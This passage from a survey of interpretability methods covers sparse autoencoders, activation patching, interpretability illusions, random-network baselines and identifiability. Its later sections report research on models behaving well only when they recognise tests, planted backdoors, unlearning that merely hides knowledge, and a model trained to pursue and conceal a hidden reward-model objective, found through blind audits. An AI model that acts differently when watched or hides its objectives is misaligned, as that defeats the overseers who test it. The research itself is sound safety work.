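All 113 datasets began with a concept that someone had already named and labelled, which gives a method fitted to those labels an advantage over a dictionary trained without them. Kenny Peng and colleagues state the defenders' position in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites.

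The study of line breaks supports this position well. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions, without looking at dictionary entries, and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The dictionary entries showed them which quantities to look for, and they used other methods to find and test the curve.

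Engels and colleagues found another advantage of SAEs over labelled probes. They used each method to find a plane containing Mistral's weekday circle at layer 8. Interventions at that layer worked slightly better with the probe's plane. When they used the same planes at layer 6, the probe's plane had almost no effect, but the SAE's plane still worked. This suggests that the SAE had found something less specific to one layer.

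Researchers can also use SAEs to find differences between models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains one on words' contextual vectors combined with the probabilities that language models assign to those words. The goal is to find specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another, without anyone having to guess them first.

Even Kantamneni and colleagues made a discovery of this sort. One SAE entry seemed to conflict with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the disputed labels turned out to be wrong. An ordinary probe could also detect the problem, once the team thought to check. But the SAE entry was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the SAE had learned it without seeing the faulty labels.

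Instability is less of a problem for discovering concepts than for listing them all. If only one SAE in five has an entry for some concept, researchers can still test that concept with labelled data and interventions. But they cannot infer much from the lack of an entry, because a different seed might have produced one.

### A sparse prior for single neurons

Neuroscientists use related methods to separate the signals in neurons that respond to more than one thing. Dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to an event's salience (how noticeable it is) and to its value (how rewarding it is). *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) describes DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), which Ba's team and two Harvard neuroscience laboratories developed to separate such components in a single neuron on a single trial.

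DUNL assumes that each kind of event component produces a response with a fixed shape over time, called a kernel. Leaving aside a function that keeps firing rates positive, the expected rate at time t is

r(t) = c + Σ zₖⱼ hₖ(t − tⱼ)

where c is the baseline, hₖ is the kernel of component k, tⱼ is the time of event j, and zₖⱼ is the strength of that component in the response. Most of the strengths are zero because events are rare. This is sparse coding with a dictionary of shapes in time instead of directions across units.

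Suppose the salience kernel adds 4, 2 and 0 spikes in three successive intervals, and the value kernel adds 0, 2 and 4. A loud but worthless sound and a quiet reward each add 6 spikes in total, and so does an event with both components at half strength, which adds 2, 2 and 2. A count over the whole period is therefore the same for all three events, and only the timing of the spikes distinguishes them.

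Each layer of DUNL's encoder carries out one step of the search that classical sparse coding uses, so the encoder can come closer to the best code than an ordinary SAE's single calculation can. Researchers have used DUNL to separate salience from value in dopamine neurons and to infer the timing of whisker stimulation from activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals.

DUNL learns the kernels' shapes from the data, but researchers choose the number of kernels and can also supply the event times. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* describes an analysis of the olfactory cortex that gave DUNL the time of every odour pulse and allowed each neuron one kernel. With those settings, DUNL could measure how strongly a neuron responded to each pulse but could not have found a second component in the same neuron.

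## Interventions, random baselines and rival explanations

A dictionary or a kernel can return only the kind of feature that its designer allowed for. Researchers therefore often check a finding by changing the network's activity, as Engels's team did when they moved Mistral's activation to another day's position on the weekday circle. Even if the network's answer changes as predicted, such an intervention can share the assumptions of the finding it tests, because the analyst chooses which part to change and what counts as success.

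### Removing parts

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets the activation of some part of a network to zero or to its average over many inputs. If a behaviour then stops, it depended on that part, at least with everything else unchanged.

A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose units A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. An analyst who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found something similar in language models, where later parts of the model can compensate for a part that researchers have removed. They called it the hydra effect.

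A positive result can mislead too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running three early video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of the games from starting. Those transistors help carry out simple, general operations, such as adding two binary digits, that only one of the games happened to need. A neuroscientist with the same data might have wrongly concluded that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors", specialized for that game.

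The causal claim was true, since the game did need those transistors, but it would be a mistake to describe the chip in terms of the three behaviours the researchers happened to test. Other methods had similar trouble, and Jonas and Kording concluded that the analyses found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. The methods may work better on brains, which differ from chips in many ways, but neuroscientists have no brain with known workings to test them on.

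### Swapping activations

Activation patching replaces the activation of one model component, such as an attention head, with that component's activation on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. The analyst runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation substituted. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling the location.

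Patching has an advantage over ablation because it uses an activation that the network really produces. It can also be more precise. To replace only the activity along a direction v of length 1, the analyst calculates

patched activation = h + (p′ − p)v

where h is the current activation, p is how far h extends along v, and p′ is the same quantity for the other input. Activity at right angles to v stays the same.

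In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the direction or subspace to patch. The analyst first writes down a causal model, an algorithm with named intermediate steps that might describe what the network does. In one of their tasks, the network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched within both pairs or within neither. A possible algorithm decides whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the two answers.

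Suppose the left pair of an input matches and the right pair does not, so the correct answer is "no". If we replace the algorithm's first step with its value from an input whose left pair does not match, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "yes". The search looks for a subspace of the network's activations in which the same swap has the same effect. It starts from an arbitrary rotation of the axes and adjusts it by gradient descent so that the network's answers follow the algorithm's as closely as possible. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

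The analyst chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of dimensions, and the method assumes that each step of the algorithm occupies a flat subspace. The intervention tests whether some subspace fits these choices, but not whether another algorithm would fit equally well.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues built a network with three units to show how a successful patch can mislead. For an input x, the units' activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

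y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the network simply returns x. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Unit 3 does all the work.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activity from the input 5:

| Activity replaced | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
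| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activations for inputs 5 and 1 have components of 3.54 and 0.71 along v, a difference of 2.83. Adding 2.83v raises the first two units by 2 each, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch therefore works as well as one on unit 3, without changing unit 3. It uses the variation in unit 1 to push unit 2 to a value it never takes in normal use. Replacing the full values of units 1 and 2 has no effect, because unit 2 is 0 for either input.

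Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they looked for it in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to the other person, so the answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP layer between them seemed to contribute very little.

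That MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity, like unit 1, cannot affect anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the position of the names in this layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and a larger one means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

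| Activity replaced | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later computation can use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the second row keeps the part that three important attention heads can read.)

The direction in the stream passes both checks. The one in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without its inert part, and replacing the whole layer's activity slightly strengthens the right answer. The team also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there with an even stronger effect. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because a patch that works in a layer with random weights is not evidence of what the layer learned.

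The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Researchers can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by slightly changing one layer's weights. Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues later showed that, across a range of layers in a larger GPT-2 model, these edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

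### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard the unexpected directions as facts about how the network distributes information. They also argue that the test for illusions would reject good explanations, including unit 3 in the toy network.

Their calculation splits the direction of unit 3, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5. By that standard, most of unit 3's effect depends on the part that cannot affect the output.

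This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov's code rescales such parts to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives exactly 5. However, the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 has the same usable part, so it passes the test too. With only one output, the toy network is too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones, although the test did separate them in GPT-2.

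Wu and colleagues' second objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They consider Makelov's measure misleading because it can be large when nothing important has changed. For example, if a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference has halved, but its answer is the same.

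The warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 did not start from such a weak preference. It favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction would bring this down to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three patches of this size would together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov's team learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only match an algorithm that always returns the other fact's answer, which explains nothing. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. Makelov's team did this for the sentences about names, testing on new names, places and sentence templates, and the misleading direction still worked.

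Both teams found the name-position signal mainly in the residual stream after layer 8, but they disagree about whether the MLP direction is part of the explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on which parts of a network one treats as real. If we rotate the toy network's axes, the suspicious direction can take the place of unit 3. They prefer an account in which the MLP layer is idle because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs, and because it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating components contained signals that exactly cancelled. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on another prior about a network's natural parts.

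### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search limits the analyst to flat subspaces. Sutter and colleagues removed that limit, with the result mentioned at the start: any algorithm then fits any network. Their theorem requires five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
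- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the matching possible. Because every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs behind any combination of swapped activations. The map can then compute the algorithm's answer itself and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if we ignore rounding, but they acknowledge that the third can fail in some networks.

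The fifth assumption excludes networks that cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover untrained models. The team tested those separately, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task of completing sentences with the right name. Only the two largest models learned the task, and the largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map scored 100% on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, while a linear map came close only at the end.

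A flexible map can also hide a real difference between layers. In a small network trained on the matching-pairs task, linear maps fitted the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. From this, an analyst could have concluded that the separate judgements about each pair were easy to find only in the early layers. Flexible maps fitted almost perfectly in all three layers.

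The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When the team tested the flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training set, it scored poorly. Testing on new kinds of input therefore catches some of the worst cases, but it would not have caught the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, which worked with new names.

The linear map's score followed the model's real performance during training more closely, which supports restricting the maps to linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this preference. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. A linear map will also miss anything that a network stores in a nonlinear form, as Csordás's small networks did.

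### A dead fish and random networks

Researchers can test how much of a result comes from their method by applying it to a system in which there is nothing to find. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. A standard analysis showed places in the scan where activity seemed to respond to the task. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), the team presented the study as an argument for correcting for multiple comparisons.

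A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and an analyst tests each one. If the analyst accepts any result that chance would produce once in 1,000 tests, noise alone should give about 15 false positives among 15,000 volumes and 45 among 45,000. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests removes most of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, where the equivalent of a dead fish is a network with random weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, can look just as plausible after researchers randomise the network. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and methods that match a network to an algorithm have all given convincing results on random networks. Correcting for multiple comparisons would fix few of these cases, because the effects are often large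 compared with guessing, though not compared with what the same method finds in a random network.

The paper therefore proposes a direct comparison. The analyst applies the method to the trained network and to B random ones, counts how many random networks score at least as high, and calculates

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

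The first test used linear probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable in any layer from those of probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did clearly better than those on the random networks.

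In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model. The model's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical structure. But an analyst who compared the trained layers only with guessing would have credited them with information that was already in the word vectors.

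### Random baselines for dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found entries that seemed interpretable. Automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these models from trained ones.

Even an untrained transformer gives each word its own vector, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a dictionary entry that is active only for "Tuesday", and an automated description of that entry will be accurate. A high score for such descriptions is therefore not evidence that the network computed anything. High scores on untrained transformers don't show that SAEs find the same entries in trained and untrained models, or that the entries for a trained model are meaningless.

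*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the comparison: it uses trained language models and makes part of the SAE random. The researchers froze, or nearly froze, either the encoder or the dictionary at its random starting values and trained the rest. They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on three layers from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better for probing with a single entry in 21 of 30 comparisons, and for changing the model's behaviour in a chosen way in 20 of 30.

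Training the whole SAE therefore usually helps, but a partly random SAE performs much closer to a fully trained one than most people would expect. The remaining comparisons found no significant difference, but they do not prove that the two kinds are equally good. Each average came from only three training runs, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

### What a random network cannot rule out

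Unlike a dead fish, a random network receives real inputs, keeps most of the information in them, and mixes it nonlinearly. This is why Luo's untrained image networks contained units that passed for place cells. If a probe does equally well on trained and random networks, the trained network may still contain the information and use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own part-of-speech test, where much of the information is linearly available in the word vectors and survives the random layers.

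The comparison measures what training added, and the result depends on what the analyst randomises. Randomising all of BERT removes whatever training had stored in its word vectors. In the Pythia test, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so the comparison isolated the contribution of those layers. Other baselines test different claims. The analyst can reset a single block of layers, shuffle the labels across examples (a variant of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks), or use a copy of the network from early in training.

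Comparing a trained network with its random copies is a weak test. The trained network can do better without using the information, and if two explanations both do better on the trained network, the comparison cannot show which is right.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader remedy, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The analyst specifies three things in advance: a set of questions about the network, a class of candidate explanations, and a measure of error. A question might be what the output would be if a certain unit were set to zero. The error of an explanation e is then

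L(e) = the average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation has the lowest error.

Familiar scores fit this scheme, including interchange intervention accuracy in distributed alignment search. There, the questions are swaps, the candidates are ways of matching an algorithm to subspaces, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The accuracy is then 1 − L. Researchers estimate it from a limited sample of swaps, and often from a search with a random starting point, so they should report its uncertainty, as is standard in clinical trials.

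The scheme does not stop an analyst from picking questions that favour a certain explanation. The paper accepts this and recommends only that researchers state their choices, so that readers can recognise assumptions as such. It exempts exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses. The extra work is often small, because shuffling labels or rotating a layer's activations requires no retraining.

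### Several explanations with the same score

More data reduces uncertainty about a score, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that would score equally well on unlimited data. A problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest possible error, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the axes.

The network with two redundant units, A and B, shows how identifiability can fail. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking that the output stays the same. In this network, the circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out "A and B" but does not decide between the other two, because the units are interchangeable.

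Further interventions do settle which explanation is right. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit "B alone" does not include A and predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out "A alone", so only "A and B" fits all the results. Adding tests can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, since a backup route may operate only on certain inputs.

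In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is by examining networks small enough that they could list every candidate. Their first approach starts with circuits inside the network and looks for an interpretation. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it fits. For a network trained on XOR, the second approach gave 56 logical formulas of limited depth that compute the right answer, and four of them mapped validly onto the same network.

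Such formulas are rival explanations because they always give the same answer but can reach it through different intermediate steps, like the two ways of computing XOR described earlier. An analyst who proposed only one of four valid formulas would have found a perfect match and had no reason to look for the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that the circuit approach also gave many incompatible results, even among the smallest circuits that reproduced the behaviour. It also reports that random networks had multiple explanations.

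Méloux and colleagues found no earlier circuit research that stated identifiability as an assumption. Researchers usually implied it by writing that they had discovered "the circuit" for a task. The matching test was still informative because it narrowed 56 formulas to four, but it would be a mistake to report one of the four as the answer instead of reporting them all.

### When rivals can both be right

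Some philosophers, including Williams and colleagues, see less of a problem here because they reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only correct one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network's behaviour, and the best choice may vary with the purpose.

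This works for descriptions at different levels, and for cases like group multiplication, where a third team showed that matrices and cosets both described the neurons correctly. It doesn't resolve the conflict between "B alone" and "A and B", because they predict different outputs when someone forces A to 1. Someone who wants to control the network needs to know which prediction is right, whatever they think about true decompositions. The choice between two explanations matters much less if they make the same predictions for every intervention anyone might care about.

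Méloux's team could list every formula because their networks were tiny and they limited the formulas' depth. Nobody can do the same for a language model, so researchers compare the few explanations that someone has proposed. If even the best of these leaves a large error, the class of candidates is probably too narrow. A small error doesn't rule this out, because an explanation that nobody has proposed could fit equally well.

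## Searching for variables nobody has named

An analyst can search for explanations nobody has proposed by starting from the network's activity, without choosing a variable first. This can reveal something that a test for named variables would miss, but only if the method can express it and someone recognises it afterwards.

### The case for naming the variable first

A named variable allows a sharper test with less data. Bernardi's team could check all 35 ways of splitting eight conditions into equal halves, but for 16 conditions there are 6,435. An analyst who chooses one split in advance can accept a result that chance would produce once in 20 tries. Someone who tests all 6,435 needs a threshold of about one in 129,000 to keep the same overall risk of a false positive. If a readout is really right 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, its score typically passes the first threshold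 after about 17 trials and the second after about 117. (Many of the splits overlap, so a less crude correction would narrow the gap.)

Researchers who suspect a particular variable can also test it straight away. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers already suspected that evaluation awareness was the relevant variable, so they could subtract a direction for it from the model's activations. The rate then rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the work that had gone into finding cleaner directions without labels.

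The advantage disappears when nobody knows the variable. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, used steering to try to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off, in 16 language models. A direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had earlier used in probes for backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about a backdoor would not know the trigger. (The general direction might still be useful for detecting backdoors, since a direction can signal a behaviour without controlling it.)

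### Activity that a decomposition leaves out

One open-ended approach is to examine what a decomposition fails to reconstruct. In the four-unit network with "ab" at half strength, two principal components left only 6% of the variance unexplained. That 6% contained the entire XOR signal, though an analyst might dismiss it as noise.

In a brain, researchers can distinguish the remainder from noise by checking whether it is similar each time the animal sees the same stimulus. An artificial network usually gives identical activations each time it receives the same input, so a better check is whether deleting the remainder changes the output.

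The remainder still depends on the decomposition. A dictionary can spread a variable over many entries, as Bhalla's team found with temperature and years. Such a variable can leave almost no remainder, so this search would miss it.

Researchers have also struggled to say how much reconstruction error is too much. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reduced the error at a given level of sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they admit that they did not know what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. An SAE with a small average error on ordinary text could still miss a rare feature that matters a great deal on a few inputs.

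### Before and after training

A second approach is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Most of what the two versions share cancels out, so the analyst does not have to guess what training added.

Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron. They studied models with planted backdoors, models in which narrow training had caused broader misbehaviour, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison let them find neurons responsible for the trained behaviour and build auditing methods that work from the weights. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This helps auditors because a description of what a neuron did before fine-tuning may still apply afterwards.

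They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score on cybersecurity questions would therefore have been poor evidence that the knowledge was gone.

The comparison assumes that the earlier version lacks the variable of interest. If a model already flattered users before fine-tuning, flattery will cancel out with everything else the two versions share. The analyst also has to compare the right quantity. Suppose a network has a colour unit whose weight to the output is 0, and fine-tuning raises that weight to 1. Colour now affects the output, but every activation before the output is unchanged. An analyst who compared only those activations would miss the change, which is visible in the weights.

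### Descriptions in ordinary language

Both approaches leave the analyst to interpret numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to describe activations in words. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate.

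The score is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

so 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The team's main verbalisers reached 0.6–0.8, which leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. The hard feature in Lampinen's network accounted for about 5% of the variance, so a description could omit a variable like that and still score well.

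The method needs no labels, but the copies wrote nonsense without initial training, so the team first trained them on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The team had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage and to list the four or five features most important for predicting the next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. A verbaliser first trained on these summaries may be more likely to mention topics, genres and expectations than, say, the shape of a curve.

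The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, and they contained false claims at a substantial rate that did not fall with training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. These findings cover only claims about the text, which the team could check against the text itself, because they had no similar way to check claims about what the model was computing.

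The best results have independent confirmation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The team suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but not the response, and found such examples when they searched the training data. Researchers would probably not have thought to build a labelled probe that could discover this.

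Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. This increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the result did not seem to replicate through the public interface.

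### Signs of test awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description treated the situation as a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

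The measure rose when the team added a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to test awareness, but the team recommend using it only to compare conditions. A score of 20% does not mean that the model represents one situation in five as a test.

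In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions revealed less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing. The main reason seems to be sampling. If a response has 4,000 tokens and only 20 of them carry the signal, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all 20 about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰). Sampling was not the only problem, since even descriptions of tokens right beside the model's remarks about a test did not mention the test.

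Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor might be unable to name its trigger even though other methods can detect it. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could also infer something that the activation does not contain. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so the team consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

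### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had other researchers try to uncover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the design, but had AI agents audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, which rates answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as a preference against recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and hide this. To succeed, an auditor had to find the common cause of these habits,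 not just list some of them.

In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the verbaliser could succeed without that access. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the verbaliser's descriptions, which labelled this as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected it to the model's other habits.

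The audit was less open-ended than it looks, because the team chose the layer using earlier work that had found a relevant feature there. In their main evaluations, the team had used verbalisers at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. Verbalisers trained at that later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who used that layer by default would probably have missed the common cause. The team had also changed the grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but favoured the agents whose tools supplied it.

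The auditing agents' expectations also affected what they found. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, apparently because they expected misalignment to start there. Those limited to the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious paper almost immediately.

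Shone and Dunlap report that neurons, too, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In other tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is the same trade-off between naming a variable and searching for one. The auditor also had a base version of the model for comparison, which an outsider examining a commercial model would often lack.

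Because someone knows the right answer when a behaviour is planted, researchers can count how often an audit misses it, and auditors cannot change what counts as success after seeing the result. But the miss rate applies only to behaviours like the planted ones. In these experiments the auditors knew there was something to find, and the model had learned about its own biases from documents in plain English, which suits a method that outputs English. A problem that emerged gradually during ordinary training might have no name and no documents describing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* endorses blind audits as a test of understanding, but also warns that models built for such experiments can have quirks that do not generalise.

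### Looking for deception and finding none

If a developer reports finding no deception inside a model, what that result establishes depends on which variable the developer searched for, what form they assumed it took, and which layers and tokens they examined. Ying's team trained truth probes on factual statements, and the probes performed close to chance when the model flattered a user, so a probe of that kind could miss flattery entirely. A linear probe's failure also does not rule out information encoded nonlinearly.

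The choice of inputs matters just as much. If 1,000 independent conversations contain no deception, the true rate in conversations of that kind is probably below 0.3%. If the method detects only half of cases, the limit rises to 0.6%. Neither figure applies to conversations of a different kind. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, its rate of misalignment on the same tests rose from 0% to about 8%, so results from recognisable tests may be weak evidence about behaviour in ordinary use.

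A record of blind audits can help determine how much weight a negative result deserves. Imagine that a model has a 20% chance of having a deceptive objective before an audit, and that the audit wrongly accuses 5% of honest models. If it catches 80% of deceptive ones, a negative result lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

If it catches only 30%, the chance falls to about 16%. Nobody knows the catch rate for deception that arose naturally, so a developer can give only the rate for planted behaviours and explain why the rate for natural deception might be lower.

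A developer could make the announcement more informative by stating these choices. For example, it might report that it trained a linear probe on layer 40 to detect statements the model represents as false, and applied the probe to every token of the model's answers. It might also report that the probe caught 85% of planted lies, all of kinds absent from its training data, and falsely flagged 1% of honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers from real use, the probe might have flagged about 100, as many as one would expect if every answer were honest. The developer would also disclose that it had not tested the probe on flattery or on plans that extend over several conversations.

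Even that result doesn't rule out deception. Ten real lies among the 10,000 answers would add only eight or nine alarms, which is within the normal variation, so someone would have to read the flagged answers to find them. The longer statement is much less reassuring than "found none", but other researchers could check it and point out what it omits.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change priorities

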